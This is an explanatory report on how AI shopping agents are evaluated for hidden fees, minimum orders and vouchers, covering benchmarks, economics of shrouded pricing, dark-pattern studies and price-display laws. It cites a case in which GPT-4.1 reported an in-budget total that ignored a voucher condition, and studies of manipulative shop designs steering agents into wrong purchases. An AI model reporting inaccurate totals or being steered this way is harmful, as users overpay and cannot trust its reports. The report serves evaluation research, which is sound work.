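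### Vouchers and budgets in ShoppingBench

ShoppingBench includes budgets and vouchers but no delivery charges. Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba, built a simulated shop with more than 2.5 million products from Lazada, an online marketplace in Southeast Asia. An agent searches the shop through tools and recommends products, and the scoring compares these with the products the researchers used to write the request. Of the 900 test requests, 250 involve a budget and a voucher with conditions such as a minimum spend. The others ask for a particular product, several products from one shop, or a product that the agent has to identify by answering a factual question.

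The paper's introduction says that real shoppers combine orders to qualify for free shipping. In the simulated shop, however, free shipping is a label on individual products, and Wang and colleagues show a product record that lists it beside cash on delivery. An agent can filter its search by that label, so it doesn't have to work out how much more to buy for free shipping. The budget score doesn't include delivery fees.

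A voucher's minimum spend tests part of the same skill, because the agent has to compare the cart's value with a threshold. But if the cart falls short, the user loses only the discount and can still place the order.

Of the four kinds of request, GPT-4.1 did worst on those involving vouchers and budgets. It succeeded on 30.4% of them, compared with an average of 48.2% overall, which was the best score among the 17 models the researchers tested without further training. OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly better on the voucher and budget requests, at 31.6%. Nearly all of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are more useful for comparing kinds of task than for judging current agents.

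GPT-4.1 succeeded in 30.4% of these tasks, but its recommendations met the budget 82.0% of the time, so most of the failures came from choosing the wrong products. The budget score is somewhat generous, because Wang and colleagues only require the total to be no higher than the budget. An agent that leaves out a product could meet the budget more easily.

Prompting the agent to reason before each action helped it stay within budget here too. Without this reasoning, GPT-4.1 met the budget in 61.6% of tasks, and its success rate fell to 23.2%. On requests for a single product, it did slightly better without the reasoning (61.6%) than with it (59.6%). Reasoning may therefore help most when the agent has to combine several prices and rules.

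In one published failure, an agent missed a voucher condition and reported the wrong total. A user wanted four pet supplements for no more than 2,601 Philippine pesos and had a voucher worth 392. The voucher applied only to products from the same shop that together cost more than 2,368. GPT-4.1 recommended four products that cost 2,724.72 in total, subtracted the voucher and reported a final total of 2,332.72, which was within the budget.

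But one of the four products came from a different shop. The other three cost 2,148, which is below the minimum spend, so the voucher didn't apply. The user would have had to pay the full 2,724.72, which is 123.72 over budget. GPT-4.1 had set out to find a shop that sold all four products, and its subtraction was correct, so a tester who checked only the arithmetic in its answer would have found nothing wrong.

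### Cheapest offers in WebMall and DeepShop

*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Fowler's request, because the agent has to find the cheapest offer across several shops and can browse their pages as a person would. It uses four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 real product offers between them. The shops have different layouts and categories, and each has a working cart and checkout. The 91 tasks include finding the cheapest offer for a named phone, finding the cheapest product that fits a description, and finding and buying the cheapest offer.

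For the price comparisons, the answer key is a list of web addresses for the cheapest matching offers. Agents enter a shipping address at checkout, but the paper mentions no shipping costs or minimum orders, and the score depends on which offers the agent found or bought. An agent that compares only listed prices therefore does everything these tasks require. In the invented egg example, this kind of answer key would make Shop A correct because it has the lowest listed price, even though it has the highest payable total for one carton.

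Agents have trouble even with listed prices. GPT-5.4, in its best setup, completed 63.3% of the cheapest-product tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus completed 54.4%. The scoring is strict, since an agent has to give every correct offer and no others, and some tasks ask for the cheapest offer on each of several models. Still, an agent that can't find the lowest listed price in a third of these tasks would make mistakes even if there were no hidden fees.

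Using the cart and checkout was much easier. When GPT-5.4 could read the accessibility tree, a text outline of a page's buttons, fields and labels, it completed every task that named or linked to a product and asked it to add the product to the cart or buy it. When it also had to find the cheapest offer before buying, its best result was 75%. With screenshots alone, it scored only 36.7% on the cheapest-product tasks.

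Peeters and colleagues also gave some agents a notepad that carried information from one step to the next. This raised GPT-5.4's score on the cheapest-product tasks from 54.4% to 63.3%, perhaps because the agent otherwise lost track of offers from earlier shops. But it made no difference to Qwen's score on those tasks, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score on searches for specific products. The evidence for the notepad is weak because each group has so few tasks that a nine-point gap may come down to two or three of them.

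Testers who add fees to a benchmark like WebMall should also allow for longer runs. With the notepad, GPT-5.4 already averaged 23 steps and $0.56 per task, and the limit was 50 steps. If the agent also had to take a cart to checkout at each of the four shops to see the payable total, it could easily run out of steps and fail.

*DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on live shopping sites. The researchers started with 50 requests from earlier benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new ones and make them more demanding. The final set has 150 requests, split evenly among books, electronics, home goods, fashion and sports. A request can specify product features, search filters such as a minimum customer rating, and a preferred order of results such as lowest price first.

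The scoring doesn't detect hidden-cost errors, although the design could in principle expose them because it uses real shops with real fees. Free delivery is one of the possible search filters, and finding the lowest price means sorting the results. For web agents, GPT-4o uses screenshots and the final answer to judge whether the features, filters and sorting match the request, but nobody calculates the order's total cost. An agent could therefore satisfy a request for the lowest price with an item whose delivery fee makes it the most expensive choice.

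GPT-4o with Google Search, which couldn't operate the shops' own pages, completed 7.33% of the tasks. Lyu and colleagues found that web agents, which could operate those pages, also had serious difficulty with filters and sorting. The study's automatic judge agreed with human judges on 86% of overall results and 82% of sorting results, so a good many of its verdicts could be wrong. Because live prices change, a tester can't rerun the same case later to settle a dispute.

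### The benchmarks side by side

Two other recent benchmarks mainly test things other than the order total. *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 400 requests on the live Amazon site, many of them about addresses, wish lists and gift cards. It separates failures that harm the user from those that change nothing. Peeters and colleagues describe ShoppingComp as a test of complicated product searches on the live web, including searches in which safety matters.

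Li and colleagues compared shopping benchmarks, and only their own, ComboShoppingBench, gets full marks for checking orders, budgets and coupons. ShoppingBench and EComAgentBench, which spreads user requirements over long tasks, get partial marks for budgets. Researchers naturally choose criteria on which their own work does well, and this comparison doesn't cover whether the agent must discover a shop's rules. ComboShoppingBench has little advantage over the others there.

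The four main benchmarks cover different parts of the problem. ComboShoppingBench includes order rules and recomputes the bill, while WebMall requires agents to move between shops and remember prices. None of the four combines a fee that the agent must discover with a check of the payable total, and Fowler's request for cheap eggs required both.

| Benchmark | Are delivery fees and minimum orders present? | Must the agent discover them? | Does the scoring check the payable total? |
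|---|---|---|---|
| ComboShoppingBench | Yes, for takeout and local stores; the ordinary shop has no shipping fee | Hardly; the store search returns them and the instructions explain them | Yes, against the budget and the agent's reported bill, but not against the cheapest order |
| ShoppingBench | No; vouchers have a minimum spend, and free shipping is a product label | No; the user's request states the voucher rules | Partly; it compares the total with the budget, without delivery |
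| WebMall | The paper mentions neither | No | No; it checks which offers the agent found or bought |
| DeepShop | Live shops may have them, but the scoring doesn't depend on them | Only if a request includes a filter such as free delivery | No; a model judges features, filters and sorting |

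## Why the lowest listed price often comes with high fees

Shops charge different fees, so ranking offers by listed price, as WebMall's answer key does, can be misleading. The offer with the lowest listed price can add the most in fees, as Shop A's did in the invented egg example. Sellers in real markets also have reasons to combine low listed prices with high fees.

### The selection effect

Let p be the listed price of what the user wants and h the hidden cost. The hidden cost is everything else the user has to pay to get it, including delivery, other fees and any extra items needed to reach a minimum order, less any discounts. The payable total is p + h.

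Suppose competition has pushed every shop to the same total of 14.00. A shop that lists the product at 5.00 must add 9.00, and a shop that lists it at 11.00 must add 3.00. When totals are equal, the lowest listed price always has the highest hidden cost, and choosing it saves nothing.

If listed prices and hidden costs are unrelated, the offer with the lowest listed price has the same hidden costs, on average, as the other offers, so the agent's choice isn't biased towards high fees. But the agent still ignores fees, so it can miss an offer with a listed price 1.00 higher and a delivery fee 5.00 lower.

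Most markets presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. If p and h are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two), the expected hidden cost at a given listed price is:

E[h | p] = μₕ + ρ × (σₕ / σₚ) × (p − μₚ)

Here μₚ and μₕ are the averages of the listed price and the hidden cost, σₚ and σₕ are their standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation is −0.6 and the standard deviations are 4 for listed prices and 3 for hidden costs, an offer listed 8 below average has an expected hidden cost 3.6 above average, because −0.6 × (3/4) × (−8) = 3.6. The buyer can therefore expect to save only 4.4 of the apparent 8.

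Individual offers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2.4. About one in fifteen offers at that listed price would have a below-average hidden cost, so an agent can pick one by chance in any single run.

The effect grows as the agent searches more shops. With these numbers, the lowest of 10 listed prices is on average 6.2 below the mean and comes with 2.8 of extra hidden cost. The lowest of 100 is on average 10.0 below the mean and comes with 4.5. The agent still saves money by searching more widely, but the extra hidden cost cancels 45% of the apparent saving.

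The negative correlation also reduces how much there is to save. If p and h are unrelated, an agent that picks the lowest payable total among 10 offers saves 7.7 on average, and one that picks the lowest listed price saves 6.2. If the correlation is −0.6, they save 5.0 and 3.4. The agent that picks by listed price therefore overpays by about the same amount on average in both cases (1.5 and 1.6), but the negative correlation raises the share of the available saving it misses from about a fifth to about a third.

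Choosing by listed price becomes worse than choosing at random when hidden costs vary so much that −ρ × σₕ exceeds σₚ. If the standard deviation of hidden costs in the example were 8, an offer listed 8 below average would have an expected hidden cost 9.6 above average. Minimum orders could produce differences in hidden costs of that size, as in the egg example.

Real fees tend to come in round amounts and drop to zero at a threshold. They don't follow a bell curve, so the formula is only a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect. A tester can estimate the correlation for a group of shops by pricing the same basket at each one and recording the listed price and the payable total.

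### The resemblance to Goodhart's law

Buyers use the listed price as a stand-in for the total they will pay, so sellers lower the listed price without lowering the total. Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy, fits this fairly well. In its popular wording, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The selection effect doesn't depend on such a response. If low listed prices and high fees already go together for some other reason, even the first buyer to sort by price will tend to get a high fee. The listed price is also part of the payable total, so a lower one saves the buyer money if the fees stay the same. This differs from a typical example of Goodhart's law, such as a school that drills its pupils for a test, where a better score may be worth nothing.

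Another difference is that people often rely on a flawed measure because they can't observe what they care about, whereas an agent can usually find the payable total at checkout.

### How sellers respond to a ranking by price

When a site ranks offers by listed price, a seller can move up the list by taking a dollar off the price and adding it to the shipping charge. The seller earns the same on each sale and sells more. Its competitors then have to do the same or drop down the list.

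In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009), Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison studied retailers that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a price-comparison site. Pricewatch at first ranked offers by item price alone and didn't collect shipping charges. It became fairly common for a seller to list a memory module at $1 and then charge $40 for shipping and handling at checkout.

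Pricewatch first required sellers to offer ground shipping at no more than a fixed charge, $11 for memory modules, and added a shipping column to its lists. Many sellers charged $11, but some left the column blank or referred buyers to their own sites. One seller warned that orders with standard ground shipping had lower priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later began to rank offers by price including shipping, which seemed to work better.

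Ellison and Ellison also estimated how a seller's listed price and place on the list affected sales, using about a year of price data from 2000 and 2001 and sales records from one retailer. For the cheapest type of module, a 1% cut in the listed price raised sales by roughly 25%, and dropping from first to seventh place cut sales by about 83%. These estimates explain why sellers would shift part of their price into shipping charges, but they come from a single retailer and don't measure that shift. The evidence for the shift is the description of the site's early history.

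An agent that sorts by listed price creates the same conditions as early Pricewatch, even on a site that didn't have them before. If many buyers use such agents, shops will have the same reason to move costs out of the listed price.

### Why honest sellers don't always win

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), built a model in which a shop that advertises its low total does not take customers from shops with hidden fees. Some buyers in the model overlook an extra charge when they choose a shop, while others anticipate it and can avoid it with a little effort.

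Suppose a shop can charge up to 10.00 for the extra, 60% of buyers overlook it, and the rest can avoid it with effort they value at 2.00. If the shop charges 10.00, only the inattentive buyers pay, and it earns 6.00 per customer on average. If it charges 2.00, everyone pays, but it earns only 2.00 per customer. It therefore charges 10.00, and competition forces it to pass the 6.00 on to all its customers through a lower listed price.

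A shop gains little by explaining a rival's extra charge to buyers, because buyers who understand the charge do best by going to the rival for its low listed price and avoiding the extra. In effect, inattentive buyers subsidize attentive ones, and neither the shops nor the attentive buyers have much reason to expose the charge. When an agent overlooks it, the agent's user becomes one of the buyers paying the subsidy.

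The argument applies only when a buyer can avoid the charge and still buy from the same shop, as with a priority fee, a preselected warranty or a membership trial that renews unless cancelled. A buyer who understands a compulsory delivery fee can avoid it only by going elsewhere, so an honest shop with a lower total should win that buyer. Compulsory fees should therefore become harder to hide as more buyers, or their agents, compare the total they would pay.

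### What late fees did to ticket buyers

StubHub, a ticket resale site, ran a field experiment in August 2015, which Thomas Blake, Sarah Moshary and colleagues reported in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021). StubHub had been showing prices with fees included. It randomly assigned US visitors either to keep seeing those prices or to see the fees only at checkout.

Visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more, were about 14% more likely to buy, and chose more expensive seats. The researchers attributed at least 28% of the difference in revenue to the quality of the tickets people chose and the rest to the number of purchases. Experienced users were affected too.

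Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the timing of a fee changes what people buy, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate the selection effect. StubHub set its buyer fees largely as a percentage of the ticket price, so the ticket with the lowest listed price would usually have remained the cheapest after fees. People overspent even though ranking tickets by listed price was broadly right. An agent could also overspend by choosing a ticket that fits its user's budget before fees but exceeds it afterwards.

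Percentage service fees in grocery delivery also rise with the listed price, so the correlation between listed prices and hidden costs can be positive. A large, efficient shop may also have low prices and low delivery fees. Whether a low listed price is a warning sign depends on which shops the agent is comparing and which charges make up most of the difference.

### Agents in manipulative shops

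Researchers have tested web agents on dark patterns, interface designs that lead users into choices they didn't intend. Examples include preselected extras and fees disclosed late in a purchase, but studies often report these together with other dark patterns.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four websites where they could switch 14 dark patterns on and off, and tested six agents running on GPT-4o. When a single pattern was active, agents fell for it 41% of the time. One pattern added a warranty to the cart without telling the buyer, and an agent fell for it if it checked out without removing the warranty. The published rate of 33.9% for this type of trick also includes a news site that demanded an unnecessary free trial. None of the 14 patterns was a fee revealed late in checkout.

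Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Their "sneaking" category includes fees revealed at checkout, but they don't separate these from added items and preselected extras.

For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and compared five agents with 29 people. They report preselected extras separately but include hidden costs in a broader category, hidden information, which also covers hidden subscriptions.

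*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result on prices that appear late. It simulates marketplaces in which exactly one product best meets each request. In one experiment, the search results showed the price of a product's basic version, and the agent had to open the product page to see the price of the version the user needed. This experiment turned off the other seven ways of steering the agent.

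| Study | What the shop did | Agents that fell for it | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Epperson and colleagues | Showed the relevant price only on the product page | 16.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 58.3% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | Not tested |
| Li, Epperson and colleagues | Preselected or favoured extras and upgrades | 10.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Not tested |
| Guo and colleagues | Hid information, such as an extra fee, behind a link | 85.3% to 91.7% | 82.4% |
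| Guo and colleagues | Preselected an extra | 63.3% to 86.7% | 55.9% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Used late fees, added items or preselected extras | 50.0% to 86.2% | 54.5% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Added a warranty to the cart, or demanded a needless free trial | 0% to 74.1% | Not tested |

The percentages measure different things. For CAVEAT, they show the share of runs in which the agent failed to buy the best product. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, bought the best product in all 60 runs when nothing steered it and in 50 when the relevant price came late. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it chose the one whose full price appeared late. Both models ran with low reasoning effort.

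This is close to a hidden-cost error, because the agent chose a product that looked cheaper than it was. But the test was easier than buying from many real shops, because the full price appeared on the product page rather than at checkout.

The high figures for hidden information in SusBench require more caution. In the example Guo and colleagues give, clicking a line of text reveals an extra fee, and an agent fails if it never clicks. Many tasks name the product to buy, so seeing the fee might not have changed the choice. Agents seldom opened such text, but the figures don't measure how much they overpaid. People rarely opened it either, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between agents and people for any type of pattern.

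In DECEPTICON, people fell for dark patterns in 31.0% of the generated tasks, and agents in 59.6% to 78.5%. The gap was much smaller for sneaking, which the best agent fell for 50.0% of the time, slightly less often than people did. Matching a human buyer is therefore a low standard for how well an agent handles extra charges.

### Whether more capable models do better

The studies differ on whether more capable agents are better at resisting dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family fell for more of them, from about 40% for the smallest model to 73.7% for the largest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with more reasoning, as its rate rose from just under 40% to 71.2%, while the rate for OpenAI's o3 stayed roughly the same. In one run, Gemini dismissed a sales pop-up, but with a larger reasoning budget it later treated the pop-up as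 a sign that the product was good.

Some of this increase may come from weak agents failing before a trick can affect them. For example, an agent can't buy an unwanted warranty if it never reaches checkout. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, compared with 38.6% for the largest. Ersoy and colleagues also found that the agents that completed the most tasks fell for the most dark patterns. They reviewed 50 runs in which weaker agents had avoided a pattern but failed the task, and found that most of those agents had got stuck or stopped too early.

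CAVEAT avoids this problem by counting only purchases of the best product as successes, so an agent gets no credit for failing early. With all eight kinds of steering on in the general store, GPT-5 never bought the best product at low reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. With high reasoning effort, Sol bought it in 90.0% of runs.

So newer models and more reasoning seem to help, at least in OpenAI's 2026 models. But Li, Epperson and colleagues also ran Sol with high effort on catalogues of 2,112 products, and it bought the best product in 90.0% of runs without steering and in none of 50 runs with it. This failure had more to do with which products appeared first than with prices being revealed late, because every run stopped at the first page of results. Good results in a small shop therefore don't guarantee good results in a large one.

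### What price-display laws require

Legal limits on how late a shop can reveal a charge vary by country and type of charge. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on unfair or deceptive fees took effect on 12 May 2025 and covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Businesses selling these must include all mandatory fees in any price they advertise. They can leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras, as long as they disclose them before the buyer agrees to pay.

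Groceries and takeout fall outside that rule, though the Commission can still act against deceptive practices. In December 2025, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle claims, including that it advertised free delivery while charging a mandatory service fee. Some states have stricter rules. Since July 2024, California has generally required advertised prices to include mandatory charges, but it exempts taxes and reasonable shipping costs, and restaurants have their own rules. US shops can therefore often wait until checkout to show the delivery fee.

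The United Kingdom has stricter rules. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, a shop that invites a purchase must give the total price, including every charge the buyer can't avoid. If it can't reasonably calculate part of the price in advance, it must explain how it will calculate that part as prominently as it shows the rest of the price. A delivery fee that depends on the basket may therefore appear as a rule, such as "3.00, free from 25.00", which the agent has to apply. If the buyer can collect the order for free, delivery is optional and the shop can list it separately.

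European Union law also requires shops to include taxes in the price and disclose delivery and other additional charges. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires this in offers that invite a purchase, and the Consumer Rights Directive requires it again before the buyer is bound by the contract. But if a shop can't reasonably calculate the delivery charge in advance, it can at first state only that a charge may apply. An agent can detect from this notice that the price may be incomplete, but it can't include the unknown charge in a comparison.

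EU and UK rules also require a shop to get the buyer's express consent to any payment beyond the main price, including for extras added to the cart. A preticked box doesn't count as consent, and a buyer charged because of one can get the money back. But users have to notice the charge before they can claim a refund, and they are less likely to notice it if an agent reports the wrong total.

It's less clear how these laws apply to minimum orders, because they aren't fees. The US fee rule doesn't cover them. EU and UK rules require a shopping site to disclose delivery restrictions by the start of the ordering process, and a minimum order for delivery arguably counts as one. The general bans on leaving out important information may also apply. Even if a minimum order counts as a delivery restriction, a shop could leave it out of its search results and first show it when the buyer begins to order,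 after an agent has compared listed prices and chosen the shop.

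## Why agents fail to find, keep or apply a shop's rules

Late disclosure makes mistakes more likely, but agents also mishandle rules they have already seen. Operator noticed Mercato's $20 minimum order but never worked out what the eggs would cost there. To choose the cheapest order, an agent has to interpret the request, find the fees and order rules, remember them while it visits other shops, apply them and do the arithmetic correctly, and report the result. It can fail at any of these steps even if it does the others well.

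Suppose a user wants one carton from the invented egg shops, and the agent chooses Shop A, which has the lowest listed price but refuses orders below 20.00. The agent may have taken "cheapest" to mean the lowest listed price. It may never have seen the minimum order, or it may have seen it and forgotten it while looking at Shops B and C. Or it may have remembered the rule but failed to apply it, and priced the order at 9.00 for one carton plus delivery. All four mistakes lead to the same choice, so a tester has to read the trace to tell them apart. An agent that correctly chooses Shop C can still fail by telling the user that the order costs 11.00 when the payable total is 12.00.

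### Interpreting the request

People leave out what they expect the listener to know. Someone who asks for the cheapest eggs delivered presumably cares what the delivery costs, but the agent has to infer that.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 phone scenarios in which a simple request depends on something the user doesn't mention. For example, a user who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still need calls from emergency contacts to come through. The agent can find what it needs to know by exploring a simulated phone. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios.

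That figure shows that strong models can miss an unstated requirement even when the evidence for it is available. It can't be used to estimate how often agents misread ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) studied the same problem in shopping. Each of its 662 tasks asks for one product that meets about ten requirements. The request states some of these outright and only implies others. The rest are in the user's profile, or the agent can learn them only by asking the right question. Across seven models, average accuracy was 51.8% when the request implied at most one requirement and 27.2% when it implied three or more. Adding requirements stated outright didn't have this effect.

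The two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, so implied requirements may not explain the whole drop. But the result is consistent with how Operator handled the internet plan, where it found the full price after Fowler asked for taxes and fees.

Asking the user for clarification helps less than one might expect. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task, usually near the start, while Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models asked in 10% to 20% of tasks. But GPT-5.4 met 70.9% of the requirements that depended on a question, compared with 68.6% for Opus.

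Agents sometimes receive conflicting instructions. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) includes a prompt for agents in WebShop, a simulated shop often used in research. The prompt contains one instruction to buy a product that exactly matches the request and another to buy the closest available product if the agent is running out of steps. An agent that buys a poor match near the end of its 60 steps has followed the second instruction but broken the first. Testers therefore need the developer's standing instructions as well as the user's request, because an agent that seems to have misunderstood the request may have been following a conflicting instruction.

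When an agent misinterprets the request, the mistake usually appears early in the trace. The agent restates the goal as finding the lowest price, sorts by listed price and ignores a delivery fee on the page it is reading. To check the cause, the tester can change only the wording of the request, to "lowest total including delivery". If the agent then reliably chooses correctly, it had misinterpreted the original request.

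### When an agent should stop looking

An agent that understands the request still has to decide how many shops to check. Each check takes money, time and steps, so visiting every checkout in a city isn't worthwhile to save two cents. The economist Martin Weitzman published a rule for this kind of search in 1979. He wrote it for a searcher who wants the highest value, but it works equally well for finding the lowest price.

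Let P be an offer's payable total, which the agent doesn't yet know, and c the cost of finding it out. The offer's reservation price r is the number that solves:

E[max(r − P, 0)] = c

Each offer has a reservation price, r. If the agent already had an order at price r, the expected saving from checking the offer would equal the cost of checking it. The rule is to check offers from the lowest reservation price up, and to stop when the best total found so far is no higher than any remaining reservation price. It assumes that the agent knows the likely range of each total and that the shops' totals are independent.

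Suppose Shop X lists a product at 6.00 and charges either 1.00 or 9.00 for delivery, with equal probability. Shop Y lists it at 9.00 and charges either 1.00 or 3.00, again with equal probability. The total averages 11.00 at both shops, and each check costs 0.50. Setting half of (r − 7.00) equal to 0.50 gives an r of 8.00 for X, and setting half of (r − 10.00) equal to 0.50 gives an r of 11.00 for Y.

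The agent should therefore check X first. If X's total is 7.00, it buys there without checking Y. If X's total is 15.00, it checks Y and pays 10.00 or 12.00 there. Including the checks, this costs 9.75 on average, compared with 10.00 if the agent starts with Y and 11.00 if it picks a shop without checking. Starting with X is better because its fee is more uncertain, so the agent gains more by checking it.

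Weitzman's rule requires the searcher to inspect an offer before choosing it. An agent that pays for an order will normally go through the checkout anyway, but an agent that only recommends a shop can recommend one it hasn't checked. If X comes to 15.00, for instance, the recommending agent can choose Y without checking its fee, because Y is cheaper whichever fee it charges. *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies buyers who can choose an offer without inspecting it.

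They also prove that a buyer who can choose an offer without checking it should never pay more for a check than the average amount by which the offer could turn out better than expected, counting a disappointing result as zero. This limit is 2.00 for X, because there is an even chance that the total will be 4.00 below its average, and only 0.50 for Y.

An unchecked shop in a trace is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The tester has to judge whether the shop's fees could plausibly have changed the agent's choice. With real agents, they often could, because checking is cheap. GPT-5.4 averaged $0.56 for 23 steps in WebMall, or about 2.4 cents a step, so ten more steps to reach a checkout would cost roughly 25 cents. Instacart's extra charges on the eggs were more than 70 times that.

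### What agents do when looking costs money

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested how the cost of information affects an agent's choices. Their working paper, revised in October 2026, has not been peer reviewed, according to Market Business News. In their simulated shop, Tool-Lab, a model has to request each piece of information about a product separately. Eight models chose between coffee products, with a goal that either specified the lowest price per weight or was worded more vaguely. Each request was either free or cost a simulated $10. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose the product with the lowest unit price.

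| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

The vague wording lowered the success rate by 5 points when information was free and by 54 points when information cost $10. The models often skipped the package weight, which is needed to calculate a unit price. They also skipped the cents, which Wadi and Ma had put in a separate field from the dollars. Because that split is artificial, the researchers repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, and models could still leave out the weight.

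The experiment shows that models may gather less information when they have to pay for it, and that a specific goal largely prevents this. It can't show how often real agents skip checking a delivery fee, because shops don't charge $10 to reveal one. *Paying to Know* (2026) notes that an agent's calls to outside tools are normally free or uniformly cheap. The averages also hide differences between models.

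The 29% may not reflect bad judgment. If each fact about a bag of coffee really cost the user $10, skipping most of them would be sensible, since the saving could hardly be that large, and the models with a specific goal would be wasting money. Perhaps they treated finding the lowest unit price as an instruction to follow whatever the expense, while a vague goal left room to weigh it. Real agents face milder pressures, such as a step limit or an instruction to be quick, which would make a more realistic test.

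### Whether training makes agents stop early

A common and plausible explanation for hasty purchases is that developers train agents to complete tasks. Suppose checking the fees raises the chance of a correct order from 60% to 70% when the agent finishes, but one time in five it runs out of steps and scores zero. An agent that checks would then succeed in only 56% of runs, so rewarding correct, completed orders would teach it not to check.

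The evidence for this is indirect. The WebShop prompt that requires a purchase before the steps run out would produce early buying even without any training. *SkillBrew* (2026), a paper on collections of written advice for agents, includes a warning not to click Buy "as a default fallback when stuck". The warning suggests that agents sometimes do this, but it doesn't show why.

Some test environments also give the agent no chance to check the bill. In the shop used in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a run ends as soon as the agent adds any product to the cart, or after 10 actions, so the agent could never see a fee that first appeared in the cart. Most runs were much shorter than 10 actions, but that isn't evidence that the agent tends to stop early, because adding a product ended the run. The paper used the shop for testing, but training in a similar environment could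 teach an agent to treat adding to the cart as the end of the job.

Results from EComAgentBench point the other way. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 averaged 15 to 17 searches per task, and Opus finished only 84.6% of its tasks. Whatever their training rewarded, it didn't make these models hurry. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one to complete orders and the other to minimize the payable total, and compare how many fees each one checks.

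### Finding the rule and reading it correctly

An agent can fail a task it would otherwise complete because it lacks one look-up tool. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an online shop's customer-service agent that ran on Alibaba's qwen-plus. The agent had read tools, which look up facts such as the details of an order, and action tools, which change things. Its success rate was 0.67 when it had exactly the read tools a task required, and fell to 0.24 when the researchers removed one of them.

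The agent kept its action tools throughout, so it could still change an order without the facts it needed. A shopping agent is in a similar position when it can press the buy button without opening the delivery terms. But the researchers removed the look-up tool, so the drop from 0.67 to 0.24 measures the effect of a missing look-up and not how often an agent skips one it could make. The agent failed a third of the time even with all the tools it needed, so access to the facts was only part of the problem.

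Agents can also search for information and find nothing useful. Du and colleagues examined 376 cases in which an agent recommended a product but failed a requirement about customer reviews. In 26 cases the agent never searched the reviews, in 164 it searched and found no matching text, and in 186 it found some text. The researchers checked 104 of those 186, and the text contained the necessary evidence in only 28. In most cases, then, the agent had looked for the evidence and failed to find it. A tester who only counts whether the agent opened a "delivery information" page would miss cases where it opened the page but didn't find the fee.

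Developers sometimes have to tell agents where to look. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) prompts a shopping agent to open a product's page when the search results show the wrong colour or size, because the agent can probably select the right one with a button there. Agents should also look beyond the search results for delivery fees, but they may have to go much further into the site to find them.

Some rules take effect without any message to the agent. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business software with thousands of automatic rules. In one example, giving an employee another piece of equipment lowers their security clearance, so they are no longer cleared for equipment they already have. The agent sees only that the assignment succeeded. When the researchers also showed agents a log of every database change, success rates rose by as much as seven times.

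Shops usually tell the user more than that software does, but a cart can change in a similar way. Removing one item may cancel a voucher or bring back a delivery fee, while the shop only confirms that the item is gone. In the trace, the agent edits the cart, doesn't reopen it and continues with the old total.

Some agents reach the right page but misread it, as Operator did when it took "-$13" for the price of the internet plan. Fowler's later request for the total may have led the model to look for a complete price instead of taking the first likely number, as it had earlier, but one run of each request isn't enough to establish that.

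Columbia Business School describes experiments in which most advanced models chose the cheapest item when it was clearly the best choice. But some ignored slight price differences, treating them as insignificant or as display errors. This mistake could matter when a cart is a few cents short of a free-delivery threshold.

A trace makes these failures fairly easy to tell apart. If the fee appears nowhere in what the agent saw, the agent didn't find it. If the fee is there but the model's reasoning gives a different number or meaning, the agent misread it. Screenshots need extra care because a reviewer may be able to read small print that the model couldn't.

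### Keeping the rule in view

An agent that compares shops may read the first shop's minimum order long before it chooses, and by then the software may have dropped that minimum from the context. Peeters and colleagues report that their agents without a notepad had to rely on a list of past actions and the thoughts they wrote at each step. If such an agent reads that a shop has a 20.00 minimum but doesn't mention it in its thoughts, it won't have the number at the next shop.

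Shopping runs can be long. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a typical run to fill a grocery basket took about 135,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Across all kinds of task, a few very long runs raised the average to 417,000. Nearly all of these tokens were input, and the count presumably includes the same text again at each step, so the context at any one step would have been much shorter than these totals.

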